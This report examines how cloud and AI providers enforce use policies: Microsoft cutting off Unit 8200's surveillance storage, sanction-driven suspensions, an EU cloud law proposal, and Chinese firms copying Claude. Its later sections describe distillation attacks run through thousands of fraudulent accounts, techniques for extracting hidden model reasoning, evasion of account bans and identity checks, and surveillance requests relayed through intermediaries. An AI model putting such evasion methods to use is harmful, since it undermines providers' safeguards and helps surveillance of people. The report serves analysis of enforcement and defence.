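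The investigators read Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and chat messages. Smith said nobody involved in the review opened the customer's files. He mentioned evidence of how much Azure storage the ministry used in the Netherlands and of its use of AI services.

Bills and usage records can show how much a customer stores, in which country, and which services it pays for. Emails can show what the customer told the engineers who built the system. None of these records contains a phone call, but someone who knows what kind of file is stored can estimate the scale of the surveillance from the amount of storage. At the ratio of storage to audio in the leaked documents, 8,000 terabytes is about 139 million hours. Divided among 50,000 suspects, that would be nearly 2,800 hours each, or 116 days of continuous audio. If most of the data was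 recorded calls, the unit was almost certainly recording far more people than its suspects. Microsoft could work out the volume from its own records, and the Guardian's sources said the files were calls.

Microsoft told the ministry its decision and let officials present evidence that their use had complied with the terms, according to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026. Microsoft did not need to prove its case in court, so the ministry had to justify its use or lose the service. Microsoft said publicly only that its evidence supported "elements" of the reporting. According to a Guardian report repeated in The Times of Israel's *IDF blocked from some Microsoft services after storing surveillance data*, it also told Israeli officials privately that Unit 8200 had violated its terms of service. Microsoft has not published the evidence,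 so outsiders cannot check how strong it was.

An AI provider that keeps no prompts could use the same method, since it still has to count what it bills for. If a police force suddenly starts paying to transcribe millions of hours of audio, the provider learns something about the force's purpose, whatever the contract says about data retention. The method works best for detecting surveillance on a huge scale and would be useless against a unit that asked a model to choose a few targets a day.

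### What the cut-off stopped

The data left the Netherlands early in the fifty days between the Guardian's report and Smith's announcement. Ynetnews reported that the unit moved it hastily after publication, and Microsoft has confirmed that the customer transferred data in August. Sources thought it might be going to Amazon Web Services. Neither Amazon nor the military would comment, and no public evidence establishes where it went.

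The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, alleges that Microsoft helped with the transfer and opened its review only afterward, The Irish Times (2025) reported. If that timing is right, the unit moved its recordings within nine days. Moving 8,000 terabytes in that time would mean sending about 80 gigabits per second nonstop. Microsoft should have been able to see traffic on that scale even if it did not help.

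The council complained to Ireland's data protection regulator in December 2025. It cited Microsoft employees who alleged that the company had helped remove evidence of the surveillance, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Helped Israel Hide Illegal Tracking, Activists Say* (2025). Microsoft told the Irish broadcaster RTÉ that customers own their data, that this customer had chosen to move its data, and that the transfer had not impeded the company. The regulator was still assessing the complaint that month, according to Al-Monitor's *Microsoft faces complaint in EU over Israeli surveillance data* (2025).

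Microsoft had reasons to let the unit move its data out. A supplier is more exposed to legal claims if it locks a customer out of its own files than if it only ends a service, and every other Azure customer would have noticed a lockout. But by the time Microsoft disabled the storage, the unit had little or no data left in it.

The cut-off was also narrow. Microsoft disabled some subscriptions, including specific storage and AI services, but kept the ministry as a customer. In June 2026 it was still supplying software, professional services, Azure storage and computing, cybersecurity work and AI services such as translation. The digital rights group EFF complained in May 2026 that Microsoft had never said exactly which services it had suspended or what would prevent similar abuse in future. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell whether another unit could do the same work through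 a subscription that Microsoft left active.

### Detection by journalists and staff

None of Microsoft's public accounts mentions an automated tool that flagged Unit 8200. The company acted about three and a half years after the engineers began designing the system, once Microsoft employees and Israeli intelligence officers had talked to reporters. Smith thanked the Guardian and acknowledged that its sources had information Microsoft could not access because of the company's privacy commitments to customers.

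Microsoft's reforms also rely on people. It promised closer checks before signing national security contracts, periodic reviews of how its policies apply when circumstances change, and clearer guidance for staff. Employees can now report concerns about how customers use its technology, anonymously if they wish, through a channel called Trusted Technology Review. The channel might have revealed the project sooner, but only if someone in the Tel Aviv office had chosen to use it.

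Several people in Israel seem to have lost their jobs because of the investigation. In May 2026 Microsoft announced in *Israel Subsidiary Leadership Changes* (2026) that the head of its Israeli subsidiary, Alon Haimovich, was leaving for a new career in technology and AI, but didn't mention the investigation. The Israeli business newspaper Globes reported that he left because of it, amid claims that the Israeli management had not been open about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. According to Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*, several managers in the subsidiary's governance department also left, and Microsoft France temporarily took over the office. The National (2026) reported that No Azure for Apartheid, an employee group that campaigns against the Israeli contracts, accused Microsoft of trying to hide its actions.

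On 7 December 2026 two advocacy groups, Ekō and The Rights Forum, asked the Dutch data protection authority to investigate Microsoft, using documents from a whistleblower. According to i24NEWS's *Microsoft faces Dutch privacy complaint over alleged Israeli surveillance of Palestinians* (2026), the documents reportedly link data at Microsoft's site in Middenmeer to a smartphone app that the Israeli government runs and Palestinians use. The allegations concern a different system from the phone recordings, and the regulator has yet to rule on them.

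Leaks are an unreliable way to enforce a policy. They depend on someone who knows about the use, objects to it and will risk a job or prosecution to report it. Many people knew about the Azure project because it involved a dedicated team of engineers and years of daily contact between Microsoft and the Israeli military. An AI model on a classified network may need few or none of the supplier's staff, which would leave fewer people able to leak.

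### Project Nimbus

In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to provide cloud and AI services to the Israeli government, including its military. In October 2025 the three outlets that had exposed the phone recordings published what they said were the contract's terms, based on leaked documents. According to The Jerusalem Post's summary of the Guardian's report, the companies may not suspend or withdraw Israel's access, even if Israel breaks their terms of use. *'No restrictions' and a secret 'wink'*, a +972 article republished by Pearls and Irritations, says the companies agreed to disregard their own terms of service.

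According to EFF, the contract also reportedly prevents the companies from denying service to particular government agencies. This would rule out even a limited measure like Microsoft's, which cut off one unit but kept the rest of the ministry as a customer. The Pentagon has sought similar freedom from AI companies, including Google, through "any lawful use" clauses, though these exclude illegal uses.

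Israel apparently wanted the ban on suspensions because it expected pressure on its suppliers. TweakTown's *Amazon and Google's secret illegal 'winking' code with Israel exposed* reports, citing the Guardian, that officials feared the companies might withdraw under shareholder pressure. Israeli officials had similar worries about Microsoft. In 2022 the justice ministry warned that French and German laws on human rights in supply chains could lead to court orders restricting cloud services to Israel, and that the Netherlands was preparing a similar law. Unit 8200 went ahead with Azure anyway and stored much of its data in the Netherlands, without the protection that Nimbus customers reportedly had.

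A contract with Israel cannot stop a foreign court from ordering Google or Amazon to hand over Israeli data. The leaked terms reportedly require the company to alert Israel secretly if the court also forbids it to disclose the order. According to The Wire, the company would do this by paying Israel a sum in shekels based on the dialling code of the court's country, followed by zeros. An American order (+1) would mean a payment of 1,000 shekels and a Dutch one (+31) a payment of 3,100. If that signal would break the law, the company would pay 100,000 shekels. The Guardian published a legal opinion that the arrangement circumvents American and European law.

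Both companies denied legal wrongdoing in statements to Android Authority, but that does not settle whether they gave up the right to suspend service to Israel, because a company can usually waive its own terms of service legally. Nearly all the articles about the clause repeat the same investigation, so they add little evidence. Globes offers some weaker support, saying the two companies are "believed" to have accepted protections that make it hard for them to cancel. The full contract has never been published, so its exact wording, including any exceptions, is unknown.

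If the reports are accurate, better monitoring would make little difference. Even if Amazon had proof that a military unit was using its servers for mass surveillance, it would have to break its contract with Israel to stop this, or wait until the contract ended and decline to renew it. Microsoft could act on such evidence because its standard terms banned mass surveillance and it had kept the right to stop it. EFF's *Google and Amazon* (2026) complained in April that both companies had refused to act on EFF's concerns about Nimbus and that Amazon had not answered EFF's letters. Their inaction could mean that the contract prevents them from acting, or that they do not want to lose the business.

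### What moving cost the customer

Replacing a supplier still takes time and money, even when another is ready. Microsoft's engineers had worked closely with Unit 8200 to adapt Azure to its needs, and the unit had to move thousands of terabytes quickly. The project also stopped being secret. The military had denied that Microsoft stored its data, but Microsoft then confirmed part of the reporting. A government that cares about its reputation abroad may worry more about this exposure than about the cost of a new supplier.

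Microsoft's cut-off probably did little practical damage to the unit, which had moved its recordings weeks earlier, though Lawfare took it as evidence that private companies can use kill switches to limit state surveillance programmes. One source told +972 Magazine that Azure had cost much more than buying the servers would have. The change of supplier probably altered very little for Palestinians whose calls were in the archive, since nothing suggests that the unit deleted the recordings.

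The unit may even have moved to a supplier with less power over it. If the data did go to Amazon, and the Nimbus terms cover it there, Microsoft's enforcement moved the surveillance to a company that has reportedly promised never to cut Israel off. Globes estimated in May 2026 that other defence units had also transferred a significant part of their cloud systems to Amazon and Google in recent months, leaving Microsoft mainly with simple applications such as office software.

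The decision also hurt Microsoft. In internal documents from 2023, the company had predicted that its partnership with Unit 8200 would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years. By August 2026 its image in Israel was at a low, according to Globes' *Microsoft appoints Nati Amsterdam Israel general manager* (2026), although civilian ministries were also leaving because Microsoft had lost the Nimbus tender in 2021, which was unrelated to the surveillance. Microsoft is large enough to bear these losses, but the same decision would be far harder for a smaller AI company that depended on one government for much of its revenue.

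The defence ministry's contract with Microsoft was due for renewal at the end of 2026, and Globes reported that both sides wanted to continue on a smaller scale. The ministry could use the negotiations to ask for the protection from suspension that Google and Amazon have reportedly already granted.

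## Microsoft's suspension of Nayara Energy, the International Criminal Court, and Europe's response

Microsoft was enforcing its own terms when it disabled services to Unit 8200. In two other cases in 2025, customers or their staff lost Microsoft services because of government sanctions, and nobody accused them of breaking a use policy. The customers were Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner, and the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague. Both cases strengthened European fears that an American supplier could disconnect public services on a foreign government's orders. In June 2026 the European Commission proposed a law to protect public bodies from this, but the protection would also hinder a supplier that wanted to stop abuse.

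### Nayara Energy and the Delhi High Court

On 18 July 2025 the European Union sanctioned Nayara's refinery at Vadinar as part of its measures against Russia over the war in Ukraine. The Russian oil company Rosneft owns part of Nayara, which has about 8% of India's refining capacity and 7% of its fuel stations, according to S&P Global. Microsoft suspended Nayara's services within days, and employees lost access to Outlook email and Teams messaging. The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025) quotes Nayara's complaint that it also could not access its own data, although it had fully paid for its licences.

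Nayara asked the Delhi High Court for interim relief under section 9 of India's arbitration act. It argued that neither the contract nor Indian law allowed the suspension, that Microsoft should have given notice, and that Microsoft had relied on its "unilateral interpretation" of the European sanctions. On 28 July the judge formally notified Microsoft of the case. By the next hearing, on 30 July, Microsoft had restored the services. Thyagarajan reported in *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored* that Nayara withdrew its petition and that the judge left it free to return to court if the problem recurred.

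The judge never decided whether the sanctions required Microsoft to suspend service or whether the contract permitted it. Nayara nevertheless claimed afterwards that the court had disposed of the petition in its favour, and WorldECR's *Indian court rules for sanctioned refiner in Microsoft services dispute* (2025) made a similar claim in its headline. The lawsuit may well have led Microsoft to restore access sooner, since it did so just before the hearing. Microsoft did not explain why, and said only that it was discussing continuity of service with the EU, according to *Microsoft restores services to sanctioned*.

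During the suspension, Nayara turned to the Indian company Rediff for email. Rediff could provide new mailboxes but could not recover the messages and files Microsoft held, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft suspends Nayara's digital tool access after EU sanctions*. The refinery also had to cut production, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes this to a shortage of fuel storage and shipowners who wanted to end their contracts. The sanctions probably did Nayara far more damage than the loss of its email.

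### The prosecutor's email account

In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on the ICC's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. On 15 May the Associated Press published *Trump's sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal's work* (Quell, 2025), which reported, citing court staff, that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Microsoft did not respond to Quell's request for comment.

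The story soon grew into a belief that Microsoft had cut off the court. Microsoft denied this in a statement to Danish media, saying it had been in touch with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection of its sanctioned official" and had never suspended its services to the court as a whole. Its president, Brad Smith, repeated the denial to journalists in June, but heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court* noted that the dispute over who had disconnected Khan continued. Microsoft later apologised to a British parliamentary committee for an inaccuracy in its evidence about the case. It maintains that the court decided which users had access, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*.

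Both sides agree that Khan lost his account after the American sanctions and that Microsoft was involved in the discussions. Nobody has published evidence that the rest of the court lost service at that time. The two sides' versions could both be true if the court's own administrators disabled Khan's account after Microsoft told them that it could no longer serve him, but no public document confirms this. If that happened, Microsoft did not need to disable the account itself, because the court had good reason to give up one account to protect the others.

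### The court's search for other suppliers

In September 2026 the court decided to stop using all information systems owned by companies under American jurisdiction, according to CNews' *Больше никакой Америки. Международный уголовный суд полностью отказывается от ИТ-сервисов из США* (2026). But ProcoliX, a Dutch provider of cloud services and secure email, turned down contracts with the court because it feared American sanctions, CNews' *Америка бьет по Европе* (2026) reported later that month. A supplier without American owners can still depend on American customers, banks or software.

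The United States imposed sanctions on the whole court on 9 October 2026. Quell (2026), in *‘Piece by piece’: Trump administration vows to dismantle International Criminal Court*, reported that American businesses had six months to end their ties with it, which gives them until April 2027. But on the same day the Treasury issued a licence, with no end date, that lets American technology companies keep supplying and maintaining the court's business software, according to Sputnik's *媒體：國際刑事法院儘管遭受制裁仍能繼續與美國IT公司合作* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, and Russia is in dispute with the court, which has issued an arrest warrant for President Putin. But Sputnik attributes the story to a Dutch newspaper and quotes a State Department spokesman on why sanctions often include such exemptions.

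If the report is right, the court can keep its American software for now, but the US government can presumably withdraw the licence. The licence also casts doubt on an earlier article, Azernews' *Microsoft ends cooperation with ICC* (2026), which reported on 24 September that Microsoft had stopped working with the court. Its only source was a defence lawyer quoted by the Russian news agency TASS, and neither Microsoft nor the court has confirmed the claim.

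### The order that disabled Claude

European AI users had a similar experience in June 2026. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two models it had released three days earlier. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check the nationality of users on shared cloud systems, so it disabled both models worldwide, according to The Next Web (2026). Older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 kept working.

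The EU took the matter up with the White House because Anthropic could not lift the order. The Commerce Department reversed its decision about three weeks later, as IO+'s *US lifts ban on Anthropic AI models in Europe* (2026) reported on 1 July. The block did keep all foreigners from using the models, but it also shut out every American customer. A provider that cannot tell which users a rule covers may have to choose between blocking too many people and breaking the rule.

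### What suppliers have promised

Microsoft has promised European customers that it will contest government orders to suspend their services, but it still has the ability to suspend them. A supplier that challenges an order in court usually has to obey it in the meantime, unless a judge puts it on hold, and three weeks without a critical service can do a great deal of harm. The promise also covers only government orders, so Microsoft could still suspend a customer that broke Microsoft's terms.

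Microsoft has promised to keep copies of its code in Europe in case customers there are disconnected. To run the code, someone in Europe would need the legal right to use it, enough machines, engineers who understood it and access to the customers' data. The copies would also soon become outdated without Microsoft's security updates. They might shorten a long outage, but would have been of little use to Nayara, which was without Microsoft's services for less than two weeks.

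Another answer is to let a local company run the service. In France, S3NS, a subsidiary of the defence company Thales, works in partnership with Google. If the local company really controls the machines and accounts, the American partner cannot disconnect a customer with a single command. It can still withhold updates or end the software licence, much as an AI developer can withhold future models from a customer that has its own copy of a current one. A local operator may itself refuse to serve a sanctioned customer, as ProcoliX did.

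The European Commission's proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) states that the special versions cloud companies have launched for Europe could still be subject to foreign laws and service disruption. The Commission has an interest in saying so because it wants to justify a new law, but its judgement fits what happened in these cases.

### The Data Act and the proposed cloud law

Existing EU law mainly helps customers leave a cloud provider. The Data Act requires providers to remove obstacles to switching and to combining several providers. This helps a customer that expects a suspension, but it would have helped Nayara much less after the suspension, because a customer needs access to its files to move them. Easier switching also helps customers escape enforcement, as Unit 8200 did when it moved its recordings out of Azure.

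The Commission's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, presented on 3 June 2026, goes further. Three companies from outside the EU hold more than 70% of the European cloud market, according to the Commission, while the share of European providers fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered. The act would sort cloud services into four "Union assurance levels" and set the level that public bodies must buy. Providers could assess themselves for level 1 but would need a yearly independent audit for the others.

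Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans* gives the Commission's working assumptions about the share of public-sector work that would fall under levels 1, 2 and 4. The level 3 share below is the remainder.

| Level | Rule on foreign control | Must the provider prevent a foreign cut-off? | Expected share of public workloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Allowed, if the provider and its data are in the EU | No | About 70% |
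| 2 | Allowed, if the provider can shield the service from its foreign owner | Yes | About 20% |
| 3 | Forbidden, except for owners from countries the Commission has approved | Yes | About 9% |
| 4 | Forbidden, including foreign control over how the software develops | Yes | About 1% |

Most public services would therefore get no direct protection against disconnection. The higher levels are for activities that help preserve "public order", in sectors such as energy and health, and in defence, policing, justice and border control. Each member state would have a year after the law took effect to identify these activities, and then up to another year to move them to a suitable provider.

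Auditors would determine who controls a provider by examining every owner with at least 5% of its capital or votes, along with vetoes, board appointments, loans and long-term commercial ties. American companies could not reach levels 3 and 4 on their own as long as the US CLOUD Act lets American authorities demand data from them wherever they store it, though a joint venture with a European partner might qualify. For innovative cloud services and AI systems, public buyers would also have to score each bidder's contribution to the European industry, but according to Mondaq this could count for no more than 15 of 120 points.

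Buyers could avoid the rules if no suitable service existed, if a similar tender had failed in the past year, or if compliance would be disproportionately expensive. Eubelius' *The Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* points out that the text does not say what counts as disproportionately expensive. Private companies would mostly be free to ignore the framework, so a European firm in Nayara's position would gain little. The ICC would probably gain nothing directly, because it is neither an EU body nor part of a member state's public sector.

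*Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (Peters, 2026) presents the view of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a technology lobby group, that the proposal is unfair to foreign companies. *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (Irion and Warso, 2026) argues that the proposal is more likely to preserve the status quo than to reduce Europe's dependence. The expected shares support this second view, since level 1 would leave most public work open to the American companies that already do it.

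None of this is law yet. The European Parliament's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), a briefing last updated on 18 November, still describes the act as a proposal, and Mondaq does not expect it to be adopted before 2027.

### No exception for breach of a use policy

The detailed criteria are in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). At level 2, a provider under foreign control must prevent any foreign state or company from disrupting the service or reaching the customer's data. It must also block any remote feature in foreign software that could seriously disrupt a system, and it must not apply foreign sanctions unless they are legitimate under EU or national law. These bans on interference have no other exception, so none covers a customer that breaks the supplier's use policy.

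Suppose a European interior ministry uses an American AI model to track protesters' movements, which the developer's policy forbids. The model runs on a level 2 service operated by the European subsidiary of an American cloud company. The developer learns of the tracking from a newspaper and asks the subsidiary to suspend the ministry. The subsidiary would have to refuse and tell the ministry about the request. To pass its audit, it would also have to show that it was "unable to comply, legally, technically and operationally" with such requests.

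The developer and the American parent company would also struggle to investigate the report. The annexes indicate that customer data may include records of how a customer uses the service, not just the files it stores. Smith explained that Microsoft relied on such records in the Israeli case. The proposed rules might bar managers in the United States from seeing equivalent records for a European police force.

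Some enforcement would still be possible. The criteria restrict foreign states and companies, so a European provider could still suspend a customer for breaking the provider's own terms. The European subsidiary of an American group might try this too, but it would have to convince an auditor that its parent had not directed the decision. A model's trained refusals would keep working because they need no command from abroad. A classifier built into the service could probably stay too, if nobody outside the EU could use it to disrupt the service. The annexes don't discuss trained refusals or classifiers.

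A provider that got this wrong would face fines, and the customer could claim compensation. Typical American software contracts deter suppliers much less because they cap liability. The deterrent would also apply where AI providers worry most about misuse, because armies and police forces would be at level 2 or above. A school's email would usually be at level 1, where the supplier keeps its power to disconnect.

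There are good reasons not to add a simple exception for use policies. A foreign government could put pressure on a European ministry by pushing the ministry's supplier to find a breach of the supplier's terms. The US defense secretary likewise pointed to SpaceX's terms of service during the Starshield slowdown. European governments can also argue that their own courts and parliaments, not a company in California, should decide what their police may do. That argument is weakest where national law permits surveillance that the policy forbids, because the company may then be the only protection for the people under surveillance.

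An exception that required a European court's permission would address much of the concern about disguised political pressure. The American Law Institute's principles take a similar approach to disabling software. Even under the Commission's wording, a developer could probably ask a European court to stop a customer that was breaking its contract, since an order from that court would not be foreign interference. But the developer would need evidence of the forbidden use, which the rules on customer data would make hard to get.

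## Bans on Chinese-controlled AI customers and the accounts that returned

Chinese companies that Anthropic had excluded kept using Claude through intermediaries and thousands of false accounts, and the activity Anthropic detected grew after it exposed the first campaigns. This happened even though an American AI company that hosts its own model has every technical means of enforcement. A ban on a customer should also be easier to enforce than a ban on a use, because the provider only needs to know who the customer is.

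### Location and ownership as tests

OpenAI mainly checks where a customer is located. In 2024 it told users in China that on 9 July they would lose access to its API, which lets software send requests to a model. It had previously enforced its regional limits lightly, according to *OpenAI Blocks China and Elsewhere*. Chinese companies competed for the customers OpenAI was dropping, and Baidu offered those customers free use of its Ernie model.

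Anthropic added an ownership test, announced in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025). Since September 2025 it has refused organisations controlled by companies from places where it does not offer Claude, such as China, wherever those organisations operate. This includes any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by such companies. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel a parent company to share data or help the intelligence services, and that a foreign subsidiary could use Claude to build rival models. The rule also applies to customers who reach Claude through a cloud company. The Decoder reported that it could cost Anthropic hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue.

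If a company in Shenzhen owned 60% of a software firm in Singapore, the firm would pass a test based on location but fail Anthropic's, which considers ownership. At 40%, the firm would fall below Anthropic's threshold, but Anthropic could still exclude it if the Shenzhen company controlled it in some other way. Ownership is harder to check than location. A provider can estimate location from a network address, but to check ownership it needs company records that a customer may not disclose. It also can't tell from an employee's personal account who owns the employer.

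Chinese companies used both gaps, according to a Financial Times investigation summarised in *Anthropic targets loopholes used by Chinese firms to access Claude, FT reports* (2026). The payments company Ant gave staff corporate Claude accounts linked to its Singapore entity. ByteDance, which created TikTok, reimbursed engineers for personal subscriptions. Both practices broke Anthropic's terms, though reportedly not American or Chinese law.

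The Next Web's *The Singapore side door* describes how OpenAI and Google openly supply Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The Pentagon has put all three parent companies on a list of firms it accuses of ties to the Chinese military. OpenAI said that nationality alone should not decide access, and that it serves some Chinese-owned companies where it can enforce safeguards and watch for misuse. A customer that signs up under its own name is easier to watch than one that hides its identity. In June 2026 OpenAI suspended API access for users linked to Alibaba after it detected suspected copying of its models. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, replied that Chinese firms should not have access to the most advanced models, wherever they log in. His objection concerns what customers may learn from a model even when they follow the rules, which monitoring cannot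 prevent.

### The campaigns that Anthropic exposed in February 2026

These companies worry about their models being copied through distillation, which means training one model on another model's answers. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but American AI companies' terms forbid rivals from distilling the companies' models without permission.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of copying Claude's abilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The company attributed more than 13 million exchanges (each a request and the model's answer) to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Most of the requests targeted Claude's skill in coding, reasoning and using software tools.

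Many of these requests looked harmless. Anthropic gave the example of a prompt for Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully, which any business might want. Anthropic recognised the campaigns because variations of such a prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and synchronised their traffic. To identify who ran the accounts, Anthropic compared network addresses and technical details of the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Other companies had seen some of the same actors on their own services.

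Anthropic did not publish start and end dates for the three campaigns. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations.

Anthropic competes with these companies and lobbies for tighter export controls, so it has an interest in making the copying look serious. But in September 2026 three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made similar accusations in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They named the same three developers along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai, and listed versions of OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok among the copied models. They traced DeepSeek's campaign back to at least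 late 2024.

Some details in the advisory are unreliable. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025, months after R1 came out. The error does not undermine the general finding, which several companies reached separately, but it is a reason not to rely on the advisory for exact dates.

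### More traffic after the first bans

In June 2026 Anthropic told senators that operators affiliated with Alibaba had used more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) notes that Anthropic called it the largest known attack of its kind. The accounts averaged only about 26 exchanges each per day, which a busy programmer could easily exceed, so a limit on each account's use would have done little to stop the attack.

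By September Anthropic had attributed far more to Alibaba. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes campaigns by seven Chinese companies since February and gives counts for five of them. The daily averages below are calculated from those counts, taking May to July as 92 days.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges detected | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
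| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

Together these come to about 190 million exchanges, nearly 12 times the February total. DeepSeek and Moonshot, which Anthropic had already named publicly, appear again with much higher counts.

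Closing accounts slowed these companies only briefly. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. In a separate case in May, Anthropic banned the operator of a platform that gave virologists in unsupported countries access to Claude, but the operator returned within days. Some of that platform's users reached Claude through a service with zero data retention, which hid the content of their requests.

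The intermediaries also serve students, professors and programmers who simply want to use American models. Uren reports that Chinese users can pay 70% to 90% less than the official price, partly because some intermediaries sell transcripts of their customers' conversations to AI developers. Anthropic found that SenseTime had bought transcripts this way. A company that buys them can copy a model without having an account that the provider could close.

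### Surveillance requests from other companies' customers

Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek also passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as if their own models had written them. In one ten-day period, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. Its customers thought they were using Kimi, Moonshot's model.

One user, whom Anthropic considered likely to be affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance records of a single person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu and asked whether the person was behaving abnormally. Engineers working for a Chinese city's police used DeepSeek to build a tool that compared people's movements with police records, and DeepSeek relayed their requests to Claude as well.

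Anthropic's rules prohibited both the customer and the use, but its systems still received the requests. The people doing the surveillance were not trying to evade the rules, because they did not know that Claude was involved. A provider that checks the account holder's identity learns nothing about users further down such a chain. Anthropic had the text of the requests, which in these cases strongly suggested surveillance, but it said it found the cases while investigating copying.

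### Countermeasures and their effects

Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation so that it can act against all of them together. It has built classifiers to detect signs of copying. If it suspects resale or access from an unsupported country, it can require users to verify their identity, and those who fail lose their accounts. Identity checks make each new account more expensive, but Uren describes intermediaries that specialise in getting past them.

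Anthropic has also made Claude's answers less useful to copy. Claude writes out its reasoning before it answers, and this reasoning is especially valuable for training another model, so Anthropic shows users a summary instead. Some companies tried to recover the original reasoning. One sent more than 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique. Most failed, but the company used the techniques that worked in a larger campaign. Because Anthropic hosts the model, it could observe these tests, but not soon enough to prevent the campaign.

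AI companies have reason to share what they detect, because a network blocked by one can move to another. In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that the three rivals were exchanging information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

The US government was slower to impose penalties. In April it promised to share information and "explore" ways to hold foreign companies accountable, which Uren ridiculed as a commitment to consider measures without taking any. By mid-June it had prepared to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on the Entity List, a trade blacklist that effectively cuts off a company's American supplies without a licence, but it held back to avoid a quarrel with Beijing. In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table"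 for covert copying on an industrial scale, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

Some evidence suggests that the countermeasures have begun to work. Zhipu tried to copy the cybersecurity skills of Claude Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, but gave up after Fable's safeguards degraded the results. Anthropic observed Zhipu's employees shift their copying to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because they judged the safeguards there to be weaker. The US agencies concluded, however, that Moonshot had extracted significant data from Fable 5 to train Kimi-K3.

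Zhipu has also delayed its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, which it had planned to release in November. A person familiar with the matter told The Business Times that increasingly effective safeguards against copying were partly responsible (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). This is the best evidence so far that such safeguards have affected a Chinese developer, but it comes from one anonymous person. Zhipu meanwhile released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, which it says matches models around three times the size.

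It will now be harder to tell what the AI companies' own measures achieve. On 19 November a US Commerce Department rule began using licence requirements to restrict Chinese companies' access to large amounts of advanced American computing power in overseas data centres. The same person expected the rule to push GLM-5.5 into 2027. If Chinese models now improve more slowly, the cause could be either a shortage of chips or better detection.

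### What the detection figures leave out

Anthropic's count of 190 million exchanges includes only those it detected. If it detected 90% of them, the total would be about 211 million. If it detected 10%, the total would be 1.9 billion. The increase since February could reflect more copying, better detection or both, and the periods Anthropic measured vary from two weeks to three months.

A fall in detected exchanges would be just as hard to interpret, because the copying companies might have stopped or might have become better at hiding. Shared signals could help Anthropic estimate how much it misses. If OpenAI used its own methods to identify 100 intermediaries, and Anthropic had already found 60 of them independently, Anthropic would have reason to think it was missing roughly 40% of such intermediaries. The true share would be higher if both companies tended to miss the same well-hidden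 ones.

The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of how much a rival has gained. Anthropic found in its own research that distillation can bring significant improvements with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. Blocking half of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges might therefore have made little difference to its models.

### Customers wrongly or needlessly excluded

The ownership rule deliberately bars some companies that have done nothing wrong. A Singaporean subsidiary that uses Claude to answer customers' emails loses access if a Chinese company owns most of it, even if it has never tried to copy a model. Anthropic accepts this because it cannot be sure what the parent company might later demand.

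Other customers may lose access by mistake. Anthropic reportedly checks the time zones on users' computers, but Singapore and Perth keep the same time as Beijing, so Anthropic cannot tell a banned company's engineer from a permitted one by the hour alone. Intermediaries also use credentials stolen from legitimate companies, whose work could stop if Anthropic blocked the account. Anthropic's reports on the copying campaigns do not include the number of customers it banned by mistake.

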